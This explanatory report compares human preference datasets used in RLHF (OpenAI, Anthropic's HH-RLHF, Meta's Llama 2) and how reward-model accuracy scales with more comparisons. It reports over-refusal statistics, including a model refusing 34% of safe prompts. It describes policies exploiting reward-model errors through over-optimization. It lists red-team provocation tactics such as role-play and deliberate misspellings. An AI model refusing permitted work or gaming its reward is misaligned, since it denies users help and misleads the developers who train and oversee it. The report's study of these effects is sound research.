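*Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) rounds the same totals to 161,000 for training and 8,550 for testing. The training figures are close to those in Anthropic's paper, which suggests that Anthropic's paper left out the test data, about 5% of the whole. The release has no separate part for the 2,000 harmlessness comparisons made with rejection sampling, and Anthropic may have left them out.

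Neither total includes the weakest preferences, which Anthropic discarded. Annotators therefore made more than 169,352 judgments, but how many more is unknown.

Bai and colleagues argued that sharing this kind of data was an easy way for researchers to check each other's safety work. They wanted companies to keep it separate from commercial data so that user privacy wouldn't be a reason to keep it secret. Many researchers used the data, and Meta included it in its training for Llama 2. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, counted more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset to test training methods or cited it as background.

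The release also let outsiders check the quality of the comparisons. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the responses that the dataset marks as the less harmful choice. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful answer, for instance by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the alternative. Some of the prompts weren't provocative, such as one asking what the person would write with alphabet soup.

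Training on this data still changed how models behaved. The auditors trained GPT-2 Large on the helpfulness data alone and then on the full dataset. The second model refused 61% of unsafe prompts, compared with under 1% for the first, but it also refused 34% of safe prompts, compared with 0.1%. A fifth of its responses contained the word "sorry". The auditors counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so some of these may have been confused answers, much like the failed responses in the data, rather than deliberate refusals.

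Researchers were still using the dataset in 2026, though not always in full. *RLTHF* (2025) uses 161,000 training comparisons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 70,781 for training and 3,805 for testing after removing samples longer than 512 tokens, less than half of what Anthropic released.

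## How did Meta collect 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2?

Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The last three batches made up 45% of the total. Meta also used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, most of them based on votes on web forums rather than paid judgments. Together, the two sources make up the 2,919,326 comparisons that Meta lists as reward model data.

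### One prompt, two responses, four grades

As in Anthropic's project, annotators wrote their own prompts and talked with the model, usually for several turns. They had to choose one of two responses and then rate the strength of their preference on a four-point scale.

Touvron and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of responses instead of ranking longer lists, mainly to get a wider variety of prompts. Comparing two responses takes less time than ranking up to nine, as InstructGPT's annotators did, which leaves time for more prompts. Meta's comparisons may still overlap, since several can come from one conversation. Meta didn't publish the number of conversations or distinct prompts, or explain whether annotators chose a response at every turn, as Anthropic's did.

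The two responses in each comparison came from different versions of the model. When Meta had a new version, it sampled from both the new version and the previous one, so the next batch of comparisons also showed whether the new version was better.

Meta used the four grades in training, which OpenAI hadn't done with its grades for WebGPT. Meta's researchers subtracted a margin m from the score gap, with a larger margin for stronger preferences:

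loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

They tried two sets of margins.

| Annotator's grade | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 |

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, the loss without a margin is 0.31. If the annotator marked the chosen response as significantly better, the large margin raises the loss to 2.13, so training pushes the scores much further apart. If the annotator marked it as only negligibly better, the loss stays at 0.31.

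The large margin improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" test comparisons and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average.

### How Meta chose its annotators

Applicants took up to four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics and some on ranking answers, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six prompts. This screening is closer to OpenAI's approach than to Anthropic's, which didn't screen annotators by agreement.

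Content managers reviewed annotations before Meta trained on them. They checked for problems such as spelling mistakes and inconsistency with the earlier conversation, which suggests that they mainly reviewed responses written for supervised fine-tuning rather than comparisons. Meta reported that annotators agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different, but it didn't publish an agreement rate for the comparisons.

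### Separate collections for helpfulness and safety

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines for each, because a response can be helpful to the person asking but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb.

For the safety data, annotators tried to provoke unsafe responses. Their instructions listed risky topics, such as crime, hateful content and unqualified medical advice, along with ways to ask about them, such as role-play, false premises and deliberate misspellings. The annotators then picked the safest response, whereas Anthropic's annotators had picked the more harmful one.

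Annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. The table shows how often each combination of safety labels occurred, and how often the final safety reward model agreed with the annotator's choice on test data.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of safety data | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

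In about a third of the safety comparisons, even the chosen response was unsafe. Fewer than a fifth paired a safe response with an unsafe one, and the reward model was highly accurate only on these.

Meta left out comparisons in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the table has no row for them. Touvron and colleagues reasoned that people would also prefer safer responses. Annotators may therefore have made more safety judgments than Meta counted, but how many more is unclear.

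A comparison alone can't teach a reward model that both responses are unsafe, so the researchers added a second term to the loss that used the safety labels directly. With this term, the model scored 90% of unsafe responses below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 73%.

Meta didn't publish separate totals for helpfulness and safety comparisons. The best evidence is an experiment on the effect of adding safety data, which used about 900,000 helpfulness samples and up to 100,000 safety samples. If those samples are comparisons and the full dataset had the same proportions, neither of which is certain, about 142,000 of the 1.4 million would be safety comparisons.

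### Fourteen batches

An appendix to the Llama 2 paper gives the size of every batch, and the running totals below are sums of those sizes. The tokens per example include the conversation so far and one of the two responses.

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
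| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 4.0 | 555 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 3.9 | 603 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 4.1 | 655 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 3.9 | 662 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
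| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 3.9 | 817 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 4.2 | 906 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

Meta's running total passed the size of OpenAI's summarization dataset (64,832 comparisons) in the fourth batch and that of HH-RLHF (169,352) in the sixth. The first seven batches made up 20% of the final total, and the last batch was larger than all of HH-RLHF.

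Touvron and colleagues attribute this growth to Meta adding annotators and to the annotators getting faster with practice. Buyers of this kind of data also normally start small. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor use the first weeks to work out what they want, and the buyer usually throws out more of the early data than the later data. If Meta collected one batch a week, its 14 batches would have taken just over three months.

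The comparisons also got harder. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to more complex ones that called for new skills. As the models improved, the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell.

Meta collected most of the comparisons late in the process, so they consist largely of long conversations and responses from the later models. By contrast, only about 14% of Anthropic's comparisons came from its final batch, in which annotators judged responses from models trained with RLHF.

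The average example was 84% longer in the last batch than in the first. The average response grew by about 100 tokens, which over four turns would explain most of the difference. Touvron and colleagues attribute the increase to an effort to collect more multi-turn conversations, but the table only partly supports that, since the average number of turns fell from 4.4 to 3.6 and then rose to 4.3, ending close to where it started.

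### Another 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets

Meta lists its own comparisons alongside seven public datasets. They differ in who or what decided which response was better.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Basis for the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 | Paid annotators |
| OpenAI summarization | 176,625 | Paid annotators |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 122,387 | Paid annotators |
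| Anthropic harmlessness | 43,966 | Paid annotators |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | Paid annotators |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | Forum votes |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | Reddit votes |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | Synthetic data |
| Total, as published | 2,919,326 | |

The rows add up to 2,920,903, which is 1,577 more than the published total. Meta doesn't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter.

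About 1.77 million of the comparisons, or 61%, are paid judgments. Another 38% come from votes, such as those on Stack Exchange answers. Dataset builders infer that people prefer the answer with more votes, but voters may not have compared the two, and an answer can also get more votes because someone posted it early. The answers are mostly human-written, so these comparisons don't show what people think of Llama 2's responses.

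Some of Meta's figures for public datasets differ from those their creators published. Meta lists 176,625 comparisons for OpenAI's summarization project, nearly three times the 64,832 that OpenAI announced. The difference is probably because the public files also contain judgments from OpenAI's evaluations. For WebGPT, Meta lists 13,333 of the 19,578 comparisons that OpenAI released. Meta may have removed the ties, since its training format required one chosen and one rejected response.

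Meta's comparisons are also much longer than most of the others, averaging 799 tokens, compared with 252 for Anthropic's helpfulness data and 440 for Stack Exchange. Meta's data therefore makes up about 65% of the text, although it is only 49% of the comparisons.

### How the data fed two reward models

Meta first trained its reward models on public datasets while it waited for data from its own annotators. It kept the public data in the mixture because the researchers saw no sign that it did harm, and they thought the variety might make it harder for the chat model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

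Anthropic had trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Meta trained a separate reward model for each, since a single model would have to learn both which response is better and which prompts are adversarial. The final safety model matched annotators' choices on 64.5% of the safety test data but only 56.2% of the helpfulness test data. The helpfulness model matched them on 62.8% of the safety data and 63.2% of the helpfulness data.

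Each reward model had its own mixture of data:

- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample from Meta's safety data and the public datasets. Touvron and colleagues describe the mixture as "equal parts", which could mean that the sample was as large as the helpfulness data or that its two sources had equal shares.
- The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, which made up 90% of its mixture. The other 10% was helpfulness data from Meta and the public datasets. This addition was especially useful for comparisons in which both responses were safe.

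The 2.9 million figure is therefore the number of comparisons Meta had available, and the safety model in particular probably used far fewer. If Meta had about 142,000 safety comparisons, this model would have trained on roughly 206,000 comparisons in total, not many more than HH-RLHF contains.

Meta also set aside 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. That would be about 14,000 over the whole project, or 1% of its comparisons. It isn't clear whether the published total includes them.

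### Five versions of the chat model

As the comparisons came in, Meta trained five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The researchers could also reuse the annotators' prompts in this training to generate new responses for the reward models to score.

Two reward models scored each response, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and Meta used one of the two scores as the reward. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On the safety test data, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low.

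Meta used only rejection sampling through RLHF-V4, then added PPO as a second step. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated responses for rejection sampling, and Meta trained the smaller models on the best of those responses. Meta did not need a separate set of comparisons for each model size.

Meta trained RLHF-V3 only on samples from RLHF-V2, and the model got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the researchers brought back the best samples from all earlier versions, which largely fixed this.

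Meta didn't specify which batches it used for each version. But the batches grew quickly, so the early versions must have used far fewer than 1.4 million comparisons. A version trained just after the tenth batch could have used at most 45% of the final total.

### What Meta left out

Meta released the weights of most of its Llama 2 models but not the comparisons or the reward models, so outsiders can't audit the data as Chehbouni and colleagues audited Anthropic's. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

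The Llama 2 paper also doesn't give the number of annotators. More than 350 people took part in red teaming, but that was a separate exercise, though Meta used some of its data for training. If each comparison took two to five minutes, the last batch would have taken roughly 8,300 to 20,800 hours, or a week's work for about 210 to 520 people.

It is also unclear how many people judged each comparison. Lambert's review, written when the paper came out, mentions three votes per pair, but the paper describes using three annotators only for evaluations. If three people judged each training pair, annotators made more than 4 million judgments. Meta didn't publish the cost, but the same review includes estimates from $8 million to $25 million.

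The comparisons covered a limited range of tasks. In the Super Data Science Podcast episode *SDS 713* (2023), Thomas Scialom, a leader of the project, said that Meta had rushed from the first Llama to Llama 2 and focused mainly on natural language rather than code. The data was also mostly in English. Chalkidis found no comparable account of how Meta used preference data in its follow-up work.

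## How large is the growth when the figures are counted the same way?

The published number of comparisons grew about 22-fold in three years, from 64,832 in OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper to 1,418,091 for Llama 2. The growth is only eightfold if the starting figure includes all the Reddit summary comparisons OpenAI released, but as much as 47-fold if measured by the amount of text. Llama 2 had between 1.2 and 7 times as many pairs as the training set for InstructGPT, which came out a year earlier.

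The table gives each project's reported figure and an estimated number of pairs. The conversions here and below are calculated from published counts, and no developer has confirmed them.

| Project | Year | Reported figure | Unit | Who judged | Best estimate in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 summarization | 2019 | 60,000 per model | Choices of the best of four | Annotators from Scale AI | 180,000 per model |
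| OpenAI, summarization | 2020 | 64,832 | Pairs | Annotators from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | 64,832 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 2021 | 21,548 | Pairs, including ties | 56 contractors from Upwork and Surge AI | 21,548 |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,207 | Prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | 199,000 to 1.2 million, perhaps 330,000 |
| Anthropic, HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 162,000 | Pairs | Annotators from MTurk and Upwork | 169,352 with test data |
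| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Pairs | Vendors' annotators, number unpublished | 1,418,091 |

Readers can easily lose track of the unit being counted. When OpenAI announced its 2019 work, it wrote of 60,000 "four-way comparisons" in one passage and just "60,000 comparisons" in another.

### Why the summarization dataset has several sizes

OpenAI's paper reports 64,832 comparisons in its summarization dataset, while Meta lists 176,625 for the same dataset. Other papers also differ on its size. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives 92,000, *From r to Q* (2024) gives 64,832, and *MA-RLHF* (2024) gives 179,000. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 93,000 pairs for training and 86,000 for validation.

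Most of the difference is evaluation data. The 179,000 comparisons in the public files consist of about 92,900 for training and 86,100 for validation. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) breaks both parts down by which models or people wrote the summaries, and its counts show that 2,284 of the validation comparisons are about news articles. Removing those leaves about 176,700, so Meta's 176,625 is probably the Reddit comparisons from both parts.

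The validation data is also much more varied. Huang and colleagues found 241 combinations of summary sources in it, compared with 47 in the training data. In some, annotators compared a Reddit user's summary with the title of the post, or with the output of a model that had never been fine-tuned to summarize. Meta could reasonably train on these comparisons, since they are also human judgments, but OpenAI had collected them to test its models.

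The training data alone has 92,858 comparisons in the public files, 28,026 more than the paper's total. Neither paper explains the difference. Stiennon and colleagues list 46 combinations of sources for their final reward model, and the public files have more comparisons for almost every combination. For example, the paper lists 12,779 comparisons between a Reddit user's summary and one from the second SFT model, while the files have 18,065. The files also have 5,614 comparisons between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, a combination missing from the paper's list.

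Repeated judgments could partly explain the difference if the paper counted each pair of summaries once and the files list every annotator's answer. But annotators drew at most 20% of their comparisons from the common pool, so repeats would explain no more than about 18,600 of the extra 28,026. The researchers also mention cleaning the dataset, which may have removed some comparisons that are still in the files.

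The right starting total depends on the purpose. The 64,832 figure is best for measuring how much data trained OpenAI's reward model. The 176,625 figure is arguably fairer for measuring how much human judgment a company gathered, since Meta also used its comparisons to check whether each new model improved on the previous one. Llama 2's total is 22 times the first figure and 8 times the second.

### Smaller gaps in the Anthropic and WebGPT data

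Meta lists 166,353 comparisons from HH-RLHF, which is 2,999 (1.8%) fewer than Anthropic released. Meta's count leaves out 1.7% of the helpfulness data and 2.0% of the harmlessness data. The similar shares suggest that Meta applied one filter to both sets, perhaps to remove duplicates, though its paper doesn't describe one. Meta's count is also higher than the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's training data, so it must include some that Anthropic had set aside for testing.

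Other papers use only part of HH-RLHF without making this clear. *MA-RLHF* reports 112,000 comparisons for training and 12,500 for validation, and describes the task as being helpful and harmless. The total matches the 124,503 helpfulness comparisons in the release, so the harmlessness data seems to be missing.

For WebGPT, Meta lists 6,245 fewer comparisons than OpenAI released. If Meta dropped only ties, ties made up 32% of the release. That is plausible for long answers that annotators could mark as equally good, but Meta doesn't explain the difference.

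### Counting pairs

Llama 2 reported 43 times as many pairs as InstructGPT reported prompts. Counted in pairs, Llama 2 had 7.1 times as many as InstructGPT if InstructGPT's annotators always ranked four responses, 4.3 times as many if they ranked five, and 1.2 times as many if they ranked nine. With the validation prompts included, InstructGPT could have had up to 1.84 million pairs, which is more than Llama 2 had.

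Counting in pairs also turns OpenAI's increase between 2019 and 2020 into a decrease. Its reported figures rose slightly, from 60,000 to 64,832, but the number of pairs fell by almost two thirds, from 180,000 for a single model to 64,832.

However, this measure favors projects that used rankings, because the pairs in a ranking overlap. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), another OpenAI paper, notes the same drawback when annotators compare three summaries of a text.

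### Counting information

Counting bits is one way to correct for the overlap. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a choice between two responses carries at most one bit. An annotator can put K responses in K! orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a full ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so ranking them carries at most 4.6 bits. Nine responses have 362,880, for a maximum of 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent pairs could carry.

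InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings therefore held at most 152,000 bits if every prompt had four responses, and at most 613,000 bits if every prompt had nine. Llama 2's forced choices held at most 1.4 million bits, which is 9.3 times the first maximum and 2.3 times the second.

This assumes strict rankings, but OpenAI encouraged ties. With ties, there are 75 possible rankings of four responses and 7,087,261 of nine, which raises InstructGPT's limits to about 207,000 and 756,000 bits. Counting Meta's four preference grades also raises its limit, to three bits per comparison, because two responses and four grades make eight possible answers. But the grades barely improved Meta's reward model, so most of that extra capacity probably held little useful information.

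All of these figures are upper limits, and annotators' disagreements lower the real amount. Suppose two annotators agree 73% of the time because each has an 84% chance of choosing the response that most people would prefer. One annotator's choice then provides this much information about what most people prefer:

1 + 0.84 × log₂(0.84) + 0.16 × log₂(0.16) ≈ 0.37 bits.

This correction cannot be applied to Llama 2 without an agreement rate, but its later batches had more near-ties and so probably contained less information per comparison. Touvron and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward model predicted only 54.7% of near-ties correctly on helpfulness test data, barely better than chance. Meta counted these comparisons, whereas Anthropic discarded its weakest preferences, so the two totals would be closer if both companies had followed the same rule.

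### Counting text

Counting tokens, by contrast, makes Llama 2's lead larger. Meta's examples average 798.5 tokens, or about 1.13 billion in total, counting one response per comparison. By the same method, HH-RLHF has about 37 million tokens. Llama 2 has 30 times as much text as HH-RLHF but only 8.5 times as many comparisons. OpenAI's 64,832 summary comparisons come to about 24 million tokens, so Llama 2 has 47 times as much text.

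Part of this lead comes from repeated conversation history. If we count only the annotator's latest message and the two responses, Llama 2 has about 708 million tokens and HH-RLHF has 29 million, a ratio of 25. The summarization data has 26 million tokens, counting the post and both summaries. Llama 2 has 27 times as many, which is not much higher than the 22-fold difference in the number of comparisons.

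InstructGPT's prompts averaged 199 tokens, but Ouyang and colleagues don't give the length of the responses that annotators ranked. The answers people wrote to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, so nine responses of 250 tokens to every prompt would be a generous guess. Even that would total 81 million tokens, about a ninth of Llama 2's 708 million.

The length of the text doesn't always reflect how much work a comparison took. Nakano and colleagues' comparisons took about ten minutes each, but in Meta's version of the data the prompt and one answer average only 237 tokens, apparently because the count leaves out the references. Hours of work might be a better measure than any of these measures, but the other projects didn't publish an average time per comparison.

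### Which conclusions depend on the unit

The table shows how many times larger Llama 2's dataset is than each of the others. Where there are two token figures, the lower one leaves out repeated conversation history. WebGPT's comparisons count as up to 1.6 bits each because annotators could also choose a tie.

| Compared with | Reported figures | Pairs | Maximum bits | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
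| OpenAI 2019, one model | 24 | 7.9 | 12 | Unknown |
| OpenAI summarization | 22 | 22 | 22 | 27 to 47 |
| WebGPT | 66 | 66 | 42 | Unknown |
| InstructGPT | 43 | 1.2 to 7.1 | 2.3 to 9.3 | Probably 9 or more |
| HH-RLHF | 8.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 25 to 30 |

Llama 2 has the larger count in every cell. InstructGPT's count would be larger only if it included the validation prompts and annotators had ranked close to nine responses to nearly all of them. Even then, Llama 2 would have more bits, and its annotators would have made about 28 times as many separate judgments. Llama 2's count is also at least eight times that of the 2020 summarization data, whichever version of that dataset is the baseline.

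Whether InstructGPT or HH-RLHF has the larger dataset is much less certain. HH-RLHF's is about five times as large by the reported figures, but InstructGPT's probably has more pairs, and either could have more bits. WebGPT's dataset was smaller than the one before it in every unit, so the amount of data did not grow at every step.

### Why this isn't an industry growth rate

The number of comparisons grew from 64,832 in 2020 to 1,418,091 in 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. The rate is 1.7-fold a year if the starting point is the 180,000 pairs used for one of OpenAI's 2019 models, and about 8-fold if it is WebGPT. The rate depends so much on the starting point that none of these figures is a reliable trend.

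Four of the six projects came from OpenAI, where each new project had a different task or way of collecting judgments. Anthropic and Meta contributed one dataset each. The increase from OpenAI's figures to Meta's therefore reflects differences between the companies, such as their budgets and the products they wanted to build, as well as any change over time.

The high end of the range depends heavily on Llama 2, whose total depends on when Meta stopped collecting. After six batches, Meta had 196,106 comparisons, not much more than Anthropic. Eight batches later, it had seven times as many. If Meta had published after six batches, the same six projects would suggest that datasets had only tripled since 2020.

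The table includes only developers that published a count. Others may have collected far more or far fewer comparisons, and a developer's decision to publish may be related to how much data it had.

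## Do reward models improve with more comparisons?

Reward models get more accurate with more comparisons, but slowly. In most tests, each doubling of the data adds one to three percentage points. At the rate OpenAI measured in 2020, going from its 64,832 comparisons to Meta's 1,418,091 would add about five points. Small gains can still matter, because a policy trained against a reward model learns to exploit its mistakes. But later tests suggest that labeling comparisons more carefully can improve accuracy as much as collecting more of them.

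### What developers had measured by 2023

A reward model's accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose, measured on comparisons it was not trained on.

Stiennon and colleagues measured their gain of 1.1 points per doubling of the data with reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added about 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points, so quadrupling it would add slightly more than the extra comparisons did. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was almost as accurate as a single person.

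Nakano and colleagues found that each doubling of the comparisons raised the accuracy of WebGPT's reward model by about 1.8 percentage points, while each doubling of the model's parameters raised it by only about 0.4. The trend for model size was noisier.

Anthropic found its roughly logarithmic trend by testing reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The trend was clearer for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two together. It was less regular with OpenAI's summarization data.

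Meta repeated the measurement as its weekly batches came in, training reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Larger models were more accurate with the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising after the last batch. Meta's researchers took this as a sign that more annotation would help further. They charted the trend but didn't give the gain in accuracy per doubling of the data.

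If the trend is logarithmic, reward models keep improving with more data, but each extra point takes more comparisons than the last. At 1.1 points per doubling, one more point takes about 88% more data, which is 7,000 extra comparisons for a developer with 8,000 and about 1.2 million for one with as many as Meta.

### What 1.4 million comparisons might have added

Going from 64,832 to 1,418,091 comparisons takes about 4.5 doublings. That would add about 4.9 points of accuracy at OpenAI's 2020 rate, or about 8 at the WebGPT rate.

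Neither figure is a good estimate of what Meta gained. OpenAI measured its rates on short summaries and on answers with web references, while Meta's comparisons came from long conversations on any topic. The reward models also started from different language models, and Meta's test data got harder as its chat model improved.

The choice of test set can affect a reward model's measured accuracy more than the estimated gain from additional comparisons. Meta's final helpfulness reward model matched 63.2% of annotators' choices on Meta's own helpfulness test data and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. The lower figure is not evidence that a million more comparisons made reward models worse.

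Accuracy also can't keep rising by 1.1 points each time the number of comparisons doubles, because people disagree about which response is better. If each annotator has an 84% chance of choosing the response that most people prefer, even a perfect reward model can match only 84% of their choices.

### Why a few points can matter

A reward model's accuracy is averaged over ordinary responses, but training shifts the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. Too much training against an imperfect reward model therefore makes the policy worse by human judgment, which researchers call over-optimization.

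Stiennon and colleagues showed this with their third reward model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They trained several policies against it, each with a different penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and had annotators compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, annotators' preference for them fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

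Testing how a reward model's quality depends on the amount of data would take many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

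Their measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log ratio in the RLHF penalty. If d is its square root, the gold score R for best-of-n sampling (picking the best of n responses, as in rejection sampling) follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α / (2β) with a value of α² / (4β), and then falls. If a better reward model had the same α and half the β, the developer could optimize twice as far before the peak, and the peak would be twice as high. For reinforcement learning the formula is similar, with log d in place of the second d.

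More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, although α and β changed less predictably with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Extra training steps alone didn't produce the benefit. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many did much better.

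Anthropic found a similar problem in human data. It split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against the first model. Early in training, both models gave the policies similar scores. Later, the second model gave lower scores than the first, so some of the apparent improvement came from exploiting errors in the first model that the second didn't share. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

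Meta's researchers argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves the chat model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a counterexample. One of its reward models ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them all nearly the same score. A policy trained against it did worse than policies trained against less accurate reward models, because the small score differences gave it little to learn from. How much a few points of accuracy help therefore depends on what else changes.

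### A formula for the value of more data

Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model as the judge, but theirs had 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the judge's comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest gold score its picks reached before over-optimization set in.

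If M is the number of comparisons, the peak gain was close to

a + b√(log M),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. This comes from a simplified theory in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve. In that theory, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Extra comparisons are wasted on a developer who barely optimizes, and extra optimization is wasted or harmful without the comparisons to support it.

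The same slow growth occurs when someone picks the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only about 3.9.

For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fits better. Growth in proportion to the square root of M explained 80%, and growth in proportion to M explained 57%. With the two larger reward models and noise-free labels, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm. The trend also held when the researchers added enough random noise to change a third of the labels.

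Increasing the number of comparisons from 64,832 to 1,418,091 would bring 50% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 according to the plain logarithm, or 43% according to the other well-fitting curve. That is a substantial gain, but both estimates assume that the trend continues well past the largest dataset in the experiment. They also assume that people's judgments work like a reward model's, which Aouad and colleagues leave for future work to test.

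### Later tests with larger and smaller datasets

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. The gain in accuracy from doubling the data depended heavily on the dataset, and was largest for SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models generally improve faster with more data.

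*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* includes a test on Anthropic's human judgments with a model of only 125 million parameters. The model's average accuracy rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the data to 65.6% with four tenths, then fell to 64.9% with half. The model may have been too small to learn more.

| Study | Comparisons | Points of accuracy per doubling |
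|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000 to 64,000, on summaries | 1.1 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Up to about 16,000, on answers with references | 1.8 |
| Shen and colleagues | SafeRLHF | 2.4 to 4.7, depending on the model |
| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* | 10% to 40% of its Anthropic data | 2.6 |

These gains were all measured on test data from the same source as the training data. Shen and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models, where more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. A reward model trained on 10,000 SafeRLHF comparisons beat one trained on 140,000 of Anthropic's, apparently on the safety questions.

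The largest test used votes instead of paid judgments. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, the kind of data that made up over a third of Meta's reward model dataset. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting answers that contained deliberate errors or missed the question. The largest also kept improving on questions with a correct answer, such as math problems. More data didn't improve results on tests of which response people prefer.

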